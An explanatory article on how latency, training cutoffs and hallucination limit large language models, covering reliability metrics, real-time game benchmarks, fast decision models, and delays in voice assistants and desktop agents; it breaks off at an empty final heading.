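# Where large language models are too slow, out of date or wrong: limits on their reliable use

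## How a language model produces an answer, and three ways it can fail a task

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots, voice assistants and many search engines use such models. So do agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a browser or a database. Three weaknesses limit which tasks people can safely give these models. The models take time to answer, most of their information dates from before a fixed day, and they sometimes state invented things without any sign of doubt.

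A single request can fail in all three ways. On Wednesday 26 August 2026, National Rail's *Find details of current incidents*, a live list of disruptions on British railways, showed buses replacing trains between Oxted and Uckfield until about 13:00. Suppose a traveller on the platform at Oxted that day asks a phone aloud whether the next train to Uckfield is running. The right answer was no in the late morning and, if the estimate held, yes in the afternoon. An answer that arrives after the replacement bus has left is too late to help. A model whose training data ended in the spring contains no information about that day's trains. If the phone replies that the train is on time, the traveller cannot tell from the wording whether the system looked up the answer or invented it.

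### Tokens, training and the cutoff date

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, while a name like Uckfield may take several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The next train to Uckfield leaves at", most of the probability goes to tokens that begin a time of day. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

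The probabilities come from the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. During training, a developer runs the model over a huge collection of text and compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average penalty. The developer then adjusts the same weights using example conversations and people's judgements of which answers are better, which turns a general text predictor into a model that answers questions.

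After training, a model's weights stay frozen while people use it, and conversations with it do not change them, as Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. A model therefore has a stated cutoff, the date when its developer says its training data end. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives its cutoff as 30 April, so the model was already four months behind on its first day. The gap grows for as long as people use it. The software developer Simon Willison reports a cutoff of January 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The stated date is only a rough guide, since a model's knowledge of a given subject may thin out earlier.

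A frozen model can still use new information if it is in the prompt. Lin distinguishes between what the weights hold, which is a lossy compression of the training data, what the current prompt holds, and what the surrounding product stores elsewhere. In retrieval, the system searches that outside store, fetches documents and adds them to the prompt along with the question. For the traveller at Oxted, it would fetch National Rail's list, and the model would only have to find the right line and restate it. Without retrieval, the answer is closed-book, meaning it comes from the weights alone.

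Lin cites a result on FreshQA, a test that includes questions whose answers change over time, in which retrieval improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0 percent. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to what current models would gain. The comparison still isolates the effect of retrieval, because the weights were identical in both conditions and only the prompt differed. Retrieval works only if the system runs a search when one is needed, the page it finds is current, and the model restates the page correctly. The search also takes time.

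### How long an answer takes

A response has two phases. In the first, which engineers call prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and produces the first token of output. In the second, called decoding, it produces the rest one at a time, since each new token depends on those before it. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) puts a scheduling delay in front of both, while the request waits its turn on the provider's machines. Agarwal, Qureshi and colleagues, in *LLM Inference Performance Engineering*, give the standard formula for the whole wait, or latency:

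latency = time to first token + (number of output tokens × time per output token)

If a model needs 1 second to produce its first token and 0.02 seconds for each token of output (50 tokens per second), a reply of 40 tokens, about two sentences, takes 1 + 40 × 0.02 = 1.8 seconds. A voice assistant can start speaking before the text is complete, so the traveller may hear something after little more than a second.

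Many current models, however, first write out intermediate working, which the user often does not see. If the same model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before its 40-token reply, the total time becomes 1 + 2,040 × 0.02 = 41.8 seconds, and the traveller hears nothing for the first 41. The model takes the same time per token as before but writes about fifty times as many tokens.

These figures are close to real ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measured GPT-6 Astra at 45 to 49 tokens per second. It also measured how long the model took, including reasoning time, to produce the first token of its answer at each of its five reasoning effort settings, which control how many tokens it uses for reasoning. The table's last column gives the model's score on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests.

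| Reasoning effort | Seconds to first answer token | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.07 | 43 |
| Medium (default) | 5.91 | 52 |
| High | 36.70 | 55 |
| Extra high | 96.50 | 55 |
| Maximum | 200.35 | 57 |

Moving from low to medium effort takes under three seconds longer and gains nine points, while moving from high to maximum takes nearly three minutes longer and gains two. That delay makes the upper settings useless to somebody on a station platform, but it hardly matters to somebody who wants a contract checked by tomorrow. OpenAI has since replaced this model with GPT-6.2 Astra. A short question may also be answered sooner than these timings suggest, because they average over a mix of work that includes prompts of about 100,000 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. There are also faster models, such as OpenAI's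 GPT-5.5 Instant, which begins its answer after 1.95 seconds in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*.

Language models read text much faster than they write it. The research organisation Epoch AI switched reasoning off and timed how long several models took to produce a first token as the prompt grew. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took about 2.3 seconds with a prompt of some 50,000 tokens and about 15.1 seconds with 850,000. Each extra token therefore took roughly 16 millionths of a second to read, whereas GPT-6 Astra takes some 20 thousandths of a second to write one. These are different models, but the gap is so large that the conclusion should still hold. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) reports the same pattern in small models that run on local devices, where the total time depends mainly on the number of output tokens. Writing is slower mostly because the hardware has to run through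 the model again for every token written.

So a fetched page of train disruptions adds almost nothing to the reading time. The delay from retrieval comes from the search itself and any extra tokens the model writes to request it.

### Wrong answers, withheld answers and confidence

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. When a model is working from documents, a statement they don't support is a hallucination even if it happens to be right, such as a correct departure time that appears nowhere in the fetched timetable. Models can hallucinate because they compute a probability for every possible next token, however little information their weights hold about a question, so the software can always pick one. The result reads as smoothly as a correct answer would.

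The alternative is abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says "I don't know". A closed-book system would have abstained if it had told the traveller that it had no live train information and pointed them to National Rail. Abstaining is less helpful than giving a correct answer but much better than giving a wrong one. A test that counts only correct answers scores abstentions and hallucinations equally, at zero.

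Whether a model abstains at the right moments depends on its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 90% confidence to a thousand answers and about 900 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. For example, a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not much use. Good calibration does let a user set the error rate. If a well-calibrated model answers only when its confidence is at least 90%, then on average no more than one answer in ten will be wrong, but it will leave more questions unanswered. If the model is poorly calibrated, the same threshold doesn't guarantee that error rate.

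### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Because chance affects each response, one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. Researchers call the share of single attempts that succeed pass@1. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents that deal with customers, added a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed. If each attempt has a 0.9 probability of success, independently of the others, the probability that three attempts all succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, about 73%. For ten attempts, it is about 35%. These lower figures matter much more than the 90% to a company whose agent handles the same kind of refund all day.

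To estimate pass^k, testers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over the tasks

Here C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *c*. With six successes in eight runs, pass^3 for that task is 20/56, or about 36%.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that averaging the pass rate across a whole benchmark and then raising it to the power *k* generally gives a different quantity from pass^k. If a model always solves nine of ten tasks and never solves the tenth, its pass@1 and pass^3 are both 90%, because repeating the tasks doesn't change the results. Cubing the average pass rate would give 73%.

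Real results fall between these two cases. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial auditing, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds on 69% of single attempts. If every task were equally hard, it would succeed three times out of three on only 33% of tasks. The measured figure is 54%, so many of its failures must be on the same tasks each time. Two other models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both succeed on 29% of single attempts, but GLM-5.2 succeeds eight times out of eight on 16% of tasks, while Kimi K3's figure rounds to zero.

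The two models have the same headline score, but clustered failures are much easier to manage because a user can find out which tasks the model gets wrong and avoid giving it those tasks. When failures are scattered, the user has to check every result. Getting the same answer repeatedly does not prove that it is true, since a model can give the same false answer eight times.

### Three questions about any task

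The people who build and use language models can reduce these weaknesses. Lower reasoning effort shortens the wait, retrieval brings in current facts, and letting the model decline to answer or checking its answers separately can stop some errors before they do harm. Language models are therefore not necessarily limited to tasks that tolerate seconds of delay, stale knowledge and some invented answers.

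The trouble is that the remedies compete. A search to refresh the facts uses up time, and so does the extra reasoning that might have caught a mistake. A model that abstains often enough to be safe may leave too many questions unanswered to be worth consulting. Whether some combination works depends on the task, and for any task it helps to ask:

- What is its deadline?
- How fast do its facts change?
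- What does an unnoticed error cost?

The deadline runs from the request to a usable response, so for an agent it covers every step, not just the wait for the first words. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*. They say that the time to first token matters most when a person is waiting, and the time to the complete response matters most when the agent works in the background.

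Closed-book answers are acceptable only when the facts change slowly enough. They work for the rules of long division, which stay the same after a model's cutoff date, but not for the Uckfield line, whose entry was due to expire at lunchtime.

The word "unnoticed" matters in the last question. When wrong computer code fails an automatic test, the model can try again. A wrong dose of medicine in a fluent paragraph may do far more harm, even if the reader had all afternoon to wait for the answer and the correct dose had not changed in years. The traveller at Oxted has only minutes to spare and needs facts that go out of date within hours, but an error would only mean missing a bus.

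## Games that keep running while the model thinks

Most tests of agents use a paused clock, meaning the environment doesn't change until the agent chooses its next action. A choice that takes a minute therefore scores the same as one that takes a tenth of a second. On a live clock, the game, market or web page keeps changing while the model decides, so a good decision can arrive too late. Games suit live-clock tests because they are easy to repeat and produce a score.

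*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on two real-time tasks. The first was simulated high-frequency trading, where faster orders got better prices. A model with 14 billion weights answered in 713 milliseconds and earned 26.5% in a day. One with 7 billion weights answered in 394 milliseconds but lost 12.9%, because its speed did not make up for poor decisions. The simulation replayed a single day's prices for two shares, so it is weak evidence about real trading. In the fighting game Street Fighter, a model with 3 billion weights did best, answering in 195 milliseconds. A smaller model was faster but fought badly, and its extra speed was no advantage because the game accepts only about five actions a second, or one every 200 milliseconds.

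Later that year, *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that advance each time the model has written a set number of tokens. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when each step lasted 32,000 tokens, but 0.05 when it lasted 4,000. An agent that had to answer within every step kept pace with the game, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. Running both at once, with the quick model using the planner's unfinished notes, scored 0.58 when steps were shortest. The games were slow even so, with six minutes per step for the DeepSeek models when the researchers measured real time instead of tokens.

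Two benchmarks from autumn 2026, RealtimeBench and Realtime-Bench, run at speeds closer to those of a real game or web page. Because their names are so similar, it is safer to refer to them by their authors, Pan and colleagues and Tang and colleagues.

### Six games on a live clock

In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) built 180 tasks from six kinds of game, including versions of Mario, Snake and Tetris. The model receives a text description of the game and a list of legal actions. The game continues under the last command until the model answers, so Mario keeps running towards the enemy. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake.

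They measure two delays. Response latency is the time from the observation to the model's response. Action age runs from the observation to the moment the action takes effect, so it includes any further wait before the game applies the command:

response latency = *t*(response) − *t*(observation)

action age = *t*(action) − *t*(observation)

In one recorded game, the snake moved once every 667 milliseconds. At tick 201 a left turn was safe, and the model chose it, but the response took 824 milliseconds. By then the snake had moved one square further down. The turn took effect on the next move and steered the snake into a decoy, which ended the game at tick 203. If the model observed the board exactly at tick 201, its information was about 1,333 milliseconds, or two full moves, out of date when the turn took effect.

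Pan and colleagues then tested two models on the same tasks, both with the games paused while the model thought and with the games running. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, at medium reasoning effort, took 19 seconds per response on average. Jev, a decision model that scores a fixed list of options instead of writing text, took about half a second. With the games paused, GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than Jev in five of the six games and averaged 43.9 to Jev's 28.3. With the games running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.51 and Jev 13.51. In Snake, GPT-6.1 Sol ate about 36 pieces of food per game when the game was paused, but only one piece in total across ten games when it was running. Its median response in the running game took 14 seconds, during which the snake moved 21 times.

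Speed alone did not produce good play either. The fastest model, JevK5 4B, answered in a quarter of a second but scored 7.42. StartLux 27B, a decision model that took 0.82 seconds, had the highest average without extra instruction, at 16.62. Jev was also close to its own limit, and its average fell by half, to 6.6, when the games ran twice as fast.

GPT-6.1 Sol might have scored higher than 1.51 with less reasoning, but Pan and colleagues tested it at only one reasoning setting. However, two language models that their makers promote as fast scored only 5.95 and 2.44.

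### What a decision model gives up

TypeSafe AI introduced Jev in September 2026 as the first of what it calls "System One" models, according to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026). "System One" comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, automatic judgement. A developer sends the model a description of the situation and one or more questions, each with its permitted answers. The model returns a probability for every answer after a single pass. It skips writing output tokens, usually the slowest part of a response.

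This speed reduces accuracy only modestly on one-off judgements. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on decisions such as whether a message is phishing. Jev was right 72.6% of the time and took 0.32 seconds, while GPT-6 Luna, a fast language model with its reasoning switched off, was right 71.2% of the time and took 1.28 seconds. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 81.1% of the time and took 2.29 seconds, but cost roughly 200 times as much as Jev. The accuracy gap was wider in forecasting, where the best decision model scored 48.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.6%.

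*SO-Arena* (2026) is less favourable to decision models. The open ones it covers answer within 0.3 seconds, but the strongest trail GPT-6 Luna by about ten points. The two benchmarks use different tasks and mostly different decision models. *SO-Arena* also treats GPT-6 Luna as an example of a slow, deliberate model, so it was probably tested with reasoning on.

Long tasks are harder for decision models because each choice changes the situation for the next one. Chen and colleagues ran whole tasks in 127 environments, including web shopping, coding and driving, and Jev succeeded in 17.4% of them. In a separate test of single steps, Jev and two other models each chose correctly 67.8% of the time, yet the other two completed 26.5% and 5.7% of the whole tasks, so accuracy on single steps is a poor guide to success on whole tasks. Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) found in *Evaluating and Benchmarking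 the System One Model Jev* that in FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, Jev almost never moves away from the goal to get around a hole.

The highest success rate on whole tasks, 32.9%, came from Gemma-4-31B, an ordinary open language model. Chen and colleagues gave each option a letter and picked the letter with the highest next-token probability, so the model didn't have to write anything. On one-off judgements this took 60 milliseconds on their own hardware (Jev's 0.32 seconds includes an internet connection). Much of the speed therefore comes from skipping text generation, which developers can also do with a general model.

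A fixed menu works only if someone writes the options and includes the right one. Adding "I don't know" doesn't reliably solve this. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, report that Jev chose that option in only 10.5% of the 162 medical questions where it was the correct answer. GPT-6 Sol, which can write text, chose it in 8.6%. The order of the options also matters. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that shuffling them turned many more right answers into wrong ones than repeating the question in the same order did, even where overall accuracy stayed about the same.

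### Lessons written by a slower model

Jev is quick and GPT-6.1 Sol plays better when it has time, so Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to write instructions for Jev. Jev first plays ten practice tasks in real time. Between games, GPT-6.1 Sol examines the failures, returns to saved points, and tries other moves with the game paused or slowed. It drafts short instructions, Jev tries them with the game at full speed, and GPT-6.1 Sol revises them. New instructions replace the old ones only if they raise Jev's score on a separate set of validation tasks.

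The instructions are rules that Jev can apply to whatever is on the screen. One rule for Mario is to release the jump button before starting another jump, and one for Snake is to keep an escape route open and not chase food into a dead end. Jev's weights stay the same, and it never calls GPT-6.1 Sol during play, so the advice only adds text to its prompt.

After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. The whole process cost about $24 in fees. The practice seems to have mattered more than the advice itself. In a one-round comparison, Jev averaged 13.08 with instructions written from the failures alone, 14.14 when only the teacher's experiments were added, 13.07 when only Jev's trial runs were added, and 19.35 with both. The variants did not all get the same amount of practice, so this evidence is suggestive and does not cleanly separate the causes.

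The same instructions also helped three other models, though unevenly. StartLux 4B rose from 12.22 to 25.05, mostly because its Temple score went from 2.04 to 64.51. StartLux 27B improved on average but got worse at Temple and Tetris. Jev's score of 24.19 is still below the 28.3 it got on paused games without lessons.

### Fifty tasks under three clocks

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 30 web tasks and 20 games. In one web task the model must win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600, and in one game it must steer a snake to five apples. The model gets a screenshot every second with the clickable elements marked, and each task is scored only as a success or a failure.

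They use three clocks:

- The Wall Clock advances the task by the time the model really takes, including delays on the provider's servers.
- The Paused Clock stops the task while the model decides.
- The Token Clock charges a fixed amount of time for each token the model generates, however fast the servers are.

On the Token Clock, the standard rate is 64 tokens per second:

delay in seconds = tokens generated / 64

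A 96-token decision therefore takes effect after 1.5 seconds, and the model misses the screenshot that arrived at one second. In Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row, each move has a limit of 10 seconds, so the model can generate at most 640 tokens per move on the Token Clock. In one game played on the Wall Clock, Gemini 3.8 Flash generated 1,501 tokens on its first move, repeatedly rechecking coordinates. The move took 12.52 seconds and missed the limit. It would have taken 23.5 seconds on the Token Clock.

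The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of two models completed on each clock. The Wall Clock figures come from the first of three runs.

| Model and reasoning effort | Paused Clock | Token Clock | Wall Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62 | 44 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70 | 30 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60 | 54 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70 | 34 | 24 |

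At high effort, both models lose most of their score under the live clock. Slow servers are only part of the reason, since scores also fall on the Token Clock, which ignores server speed. The Token Clock also ignores network delays and the time spent processing the screenshot, which probably explains why scores are higher on it than on the Wall Clock. Faster chips and decoding methods could narrow the gap between the two clocks, but they would not reduce the 1,501 tokens that a model writes to place a stone.

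The best model on the Wall Clock was GPT-6 Astra at high effort, which completed 44% of tasks in its best run and 42.7% on average. It completed 36% of tasks in all three runs (pass^3) and failed 50% in all three. It therefore mostly failed the same tasks each time, and retrying would lead to few more successes. Tang and colleagues did not run GPT-6 Astra on the Paused Clock, so it's unclear how many of those failures the clock caused.

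GPT-6 Astra sorted the failures of all 12 models by cause and attributed 41% of the 2,326 it could label to handling time badly. These included overlong reasoning (19%), acting when the task called for waiting or the reverse (13%), and missing a change on the screen (9%). In one such case, GPT-5.6 Sol had to close bookings for cancelled cruises. It did so, but a later order update reopened one. The model received a screenshot showing this, waited ten seconds and moved on, leaving the cruise on sale. Most of the remaining failures were unfinished attempts, wrong clicks and similar errors. An AI judge's labels are only a rough guide, particularly when the judge is also one of the models being tested, as it was here.

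### When more reasoning hurts

On the Paused Clock, higher reasoning effort helped all six models that Tang and colleagues tried, but they describe its effect under time pressure as mixed. On the Token Clock, for example, Claude Opus 5 fell from 44% to 30% with higher effort, while Kimi K3 rose from 24% to 36%.

In the fuller Wall Clock results, averaged over three runs, six of the nine models tested at both low and high reasoning effort did better at low effort. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 18.0% at low effort to 10.7% at high effort, and Kimi K3 dropped from 13.3% to 6.7%. The other three models gained at most 1.3 percentage points from high effort. One of them was GPT-6 Astra, whose pass^3 also rose from 30% to 36%. It had time for the extra reasoning because this added only about 0.65 seconds to each decision, compared with more than two seconds for Kimi K3.

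Jev did much worse here than GPT-6 Astra, although it answered in 0.47 seconds and GPT-6 Astra took about 4. Jev's reported average is 12%, but this seems to count the 20 games as failures, although Tang and colleagues did not test it on them because it cannot process screenshots. On the web tasks alone, its average would be about 20%, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A four-second delay does far more harm in a game where a snake moves every 667 milliseconds than in an auction or on a booking page, where the slower but more capable model can therefore do better.

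### People and agents on the same tasks

Tang and colleagues also recruited 27 people online, and five of them attempted each task. In the games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%. Over all 50 tasks, this works out to about 33% for people and 43% for GPT-6 Astra, though people would have had the higher overall rate if more of the tasks had been games.

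The games result fits the timings, since people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while agents took 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. The web result is more surprising, because participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting the clock. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules, while models could interpret detailed instructions quickly. The participants were not trained booking clerks, and practice might have raised their scores considerably. Still, the comparison shows that a language model can beat ordinary people at some timed tasks when most of the work is reading and following rules.

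### Training with the clock running

The models in these benchmarks were mostly trained in settings that pause while they think. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to play Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger. A version trained with the game paused lost at least 97% of its reward when the researchers cut the time per game step, measured in tokens, from 400 to 50. At Tang and colleagues' rate of 64 tokens per second, 50 tokens take about 0.8 seconds.

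They then made three changes, one after another, and measured the reward in Snake at 50 tokens per step. Training on a game that keeps running raised the reward from 0.02 to 0.55. Feeding new observations to the model while it was reasoning raised it to 0.60, and starting with slow games and gradually speeding them up raised it to 0.85. On a version of Snake that the model had not trained on, the three changes together raised the reward from 0.01 to 0.60.

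The trained model also beat a version that acted immediately, without reasoning, by an average of 33% on the tasks used in training. This suggests that a model can learn to reason briefly and still act in time, which matters for the case for decision models. The evidence so far covers one small model and two simple games.

### From games to other deadlines

The effect of a delay in a live task depends on how much changes between the observation and the action. GPT-6 Astra's four seconds per decision would make almost no difference to the traveller at Oxted, whose line was closed for hours. GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 1.51 is good evidence against letting that model, at that setting, steer anything that moves several times a second, but it is no evidence against using it to check train times.

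The effect of a delay also depends on what the system does while it waits. The snake in a game of Snake cannot stop, so when an answer is late it keeps moving under the old command. A car in traffic has much the same problem. Many other systems have a safer default. A booking page stays open until the seats are gone, and engineers can program a warehouse robot to stand still until it receives an instruction.

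The games are easier than physical work in some ways. Pan and colleagues give the model an exact description of the board, whereas a robot must work out its surroundings from camera images, which takes time and introduces mistakes. Their coaching method also needs saved moments that GPT-6.1 Sol can replay or environments it can reset. This is simple in Mario, but a robot that has dropped a glass cannot undo the drop. Developers would have to let the robot practise in a simulator, and the quality of the lessons would depend on how accurate the simulator's physics was.

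## Voice assistants, desktop agents and robots: where delay comes from and how it is cut

How much delay is acceptable depends on the task. A person in conversation expects a reply within a fraction of a second, someone at a screen will wait several seconds, and a moving robot may need a new command every few milliseconds.

### Three deadlines

*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) timed answers to yes-or-no questions in natural conversations in ten languages. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, according to the review *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, and ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. The Japanese average implies that many answers begin before the question has ended. A newer study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average gap of 59 milliseconds.

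People manage this by preparing early. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) puts the time it takes to produce speech at over 600 milliseconds, so a listener must predict the end of the question and plan a reply while still hearing it. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* points out that comparing this figure with the speed of real conversation is a little unfair. The 600 milliseconds come mostly from laboratory tasks such as naming pictures, while many quick turns in real conversation are just acknowledgements or open with a filler word. A voice assistant can also use a filler, such as "let me check", while the model works.

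Designers of screen interfaces often use three response-time limits from Jakob Nielsen's *Usability Engineering* (1993). A response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within a second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and after about ten seconds the user's attention wanders. GPT-6 Astra begins its answer within ten seconds at medium reasoning effort but takes far longer to begin at high effort.

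Robots need the fastest responses. In 2025 the robotics company Figure described a humanoid whose fast controller, part of a system called Helix, updates its movements 200 times a second, or once every 5 milliseconds. GPT-6 Astra takes about 20 milliseconds to write one token. Such a model cannot write out each movement in time, so a faster controller has to move the joints.

### Why writing is slow

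To compute one token, a chip must bring the model's weights from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The arithmetic is quick, and the circuits spend most of their time waiting for weights to arrive. For a single conversation, this sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can read about 3,350 billion bytes a second. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, every token requires 70 billion bytes, and the ceiling is 3,350 / 70, or about 48 tokens per second. (GPT-6 Astra's measured speed is similar, but by coincidence, since the largest models run across many chips.)

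Only the weights used for each token count toward this ceiling. Many current models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. If the same model used 10 billion of its 70 billion weights per token, the ceiling would rise to 335 tokens per second, though the chip would still need enough memory to hold all 70 billion.

This limit slows prompt processing much less, because the chip can fetch the weights once and apply them to thousands of prompt tokens together. Providers similarly generate the next token for many users in one pass, which makes each token much cheaper but doesn't make any one user's text appear sooner. Splitting a model across four chips does speed up each user's text, because the chips can read different parts of the model simultaneously, although exchanging results takes up some of the time saved.

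### Queues, distance and long prompts

A request may also have to wait before any of this starts. In the simplest textbook queue, with one server and random arrivals and job lengths, the average time from arrival to completion is:

average time = processing time / (1 − share of time the server is busy)

A one-second job takes two seconds on average when the server is busy half the time, and ten seconds when it is busy 90% of the time. AI providers run many requests at once on many machines, so their delays rise less steeply with load, but the same model can still be faster at some hours than at others.

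Distance adds a delay that faster chips can't remove. Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal from Sydney to California and back, about 24,000 kilometres, takes at least 0.12 seconds. That is more than half the usual gap between speakers in a conversation. A very long prompt can add more than ten seconds, according to Epoch AI's timings.

Sometimes the model accounts for less than half of the wait. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, timed agents built on Gemini 3 Flash. Calls to the model took the largest share of the time in coding tasks, but in web search, waiting for outside web services took 49% and summarising pages locally took 10.5%. A faster model could therefore cut the total time for web search by at most about 40%.

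### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Suppose the traveller at Oxted asks the phone about the Uckfield train, and the phone uses three programs in turn. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. The table tracks the delay from the moment the traveller stops speaking. The third figure is Artificial Analysis's measured time for GPT-5.5 Instant, and the others are plausible assumptions.

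| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Wait for enough silence to conclude that the question is over | 0.50 |
| Finish the transcript | 0.20 |
| Produce the first token of the reply | 1.95 |
| Write ten more tokens, enough for a first phrase | 0.20 |
| Produce the first sound | 0.15 |
| Total | 3.00 |

Three seconds is about fourteen times the average gap between speakers in human conversation, even though the stages already overlap. The recogniser transcribes while the traveller is talking, and the synthesiser starts on the first phrase while the model writes the second. The half-second of silence that the assistant waits for is harder to remove, because an assistant that waits only 0.2 seconds will interrupt people who pause to think. Developers can train a system to predict the end of a question from its wording and intonation, as human listeners do, but some predictions will be wrong.

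This exchange also leaves out the search for that day's trains, which adds at least one more model call and a web request.

Other systems process audio directly, converting short slices of sound into tokens and producing sound tokens in return, so they need no separate recogniser or synthesiser. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, the company reported an average response time of 0.32 seconds for audio, against 5.4 seconds for its earlier chain built around GPT-4. Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, listens and speaks at the same time. Kyutai reported in 2024 that Moshi's delay was about 0.2 seconds in practice. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and Google's Gemini Live are newer products for live conversation.

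The 2024 figures are the developers' own, and a caller on a weak mobile connection will wait longer. Still, they show that a language model can keep up with conversation when it answers immediately. If it first reasons for 2,000 tokens or searches the web, the delay returns, however the system handles sound. Direct audio also makes answers harder to check, because there may be no finished text for another program to inspect before the user hears them.

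### Where desktop agents lose time

A desktop agent operates ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) timed two such agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. An agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimate would take a person with basic computer skills less than 30 seconds.

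At each step, Agent S2 takes a screenshot, then uses a large model to plan the next action and a smaller model to find where to click. After the click, it uses the large model to check whether the action worked. GTA1 requests several plans in parallel and uses a model to judge them. The table gives the average share of time each activity took.

| Activity | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53% | 75% |
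| Reflecting on the last action | 34% | not used |
| Judging between plans | not used | 23% |
| Finding where to click | 4% | 2% |
| Screenshots and actions | 3% | 1% |

Depending on the application, planning and reflection together took between 76% and 96% of Agent S2's time. A faster mouse would achieve almost nothing.

Later steps were also slower than early ones, because each prompt contained the history of all previous steps, including old screenshots. Abhyankar and colleagues attribute most of the time in these calls to reading the long prompts. In a similar agent today, most of the delay would probably come from writing. GTA1's planner read about 87 million tokens and wrote about 10 million, and current models take around a thousand times as long to write a token as to read one. Abhyankar and colleagues also expect writing to become the bottleneck as models reason more and providers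 adopt prefix caching, which avoids reprocessing the unchanged beginning of a prompt.

Repeated mistakes took up much of the time. When GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine, the planner correctly chose to click the settings list, but the smaller model kept returning a position near the browser's tabs. One such loop took 18 steps and 27 minutes, and cost $8.47. A program that detected the repetition and returned to an earlier screen would have saved more time than a faster chip.

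Agents can also carry out several actions from each plan, as a person does when clicking on a cell, typing a formula and filling a column without stopping to reconsider. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out short sequences of human actions for all 369 OSWorld tasks. Grouping actions that need only one look at the screen cut the average spreadsheet task from 13.2 steps to 4.5. But if a pop-up appears after the first action, the agent may type the formula into the wrong window.

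They also report that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. These figures don't measure extra steps alone, because they come from dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, by efficiency scores that also penalise long failures. The timing study used GPT-4.1 and o3, which date from 2025. Agent S2 once spent over 40 minutes on 50 steps, or about 48 seconds each, whereas the agents that Tang and colleagues tested in autumn 2026 took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds per action. The tasks were different, but the improvement is large.

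### Ways to write faster

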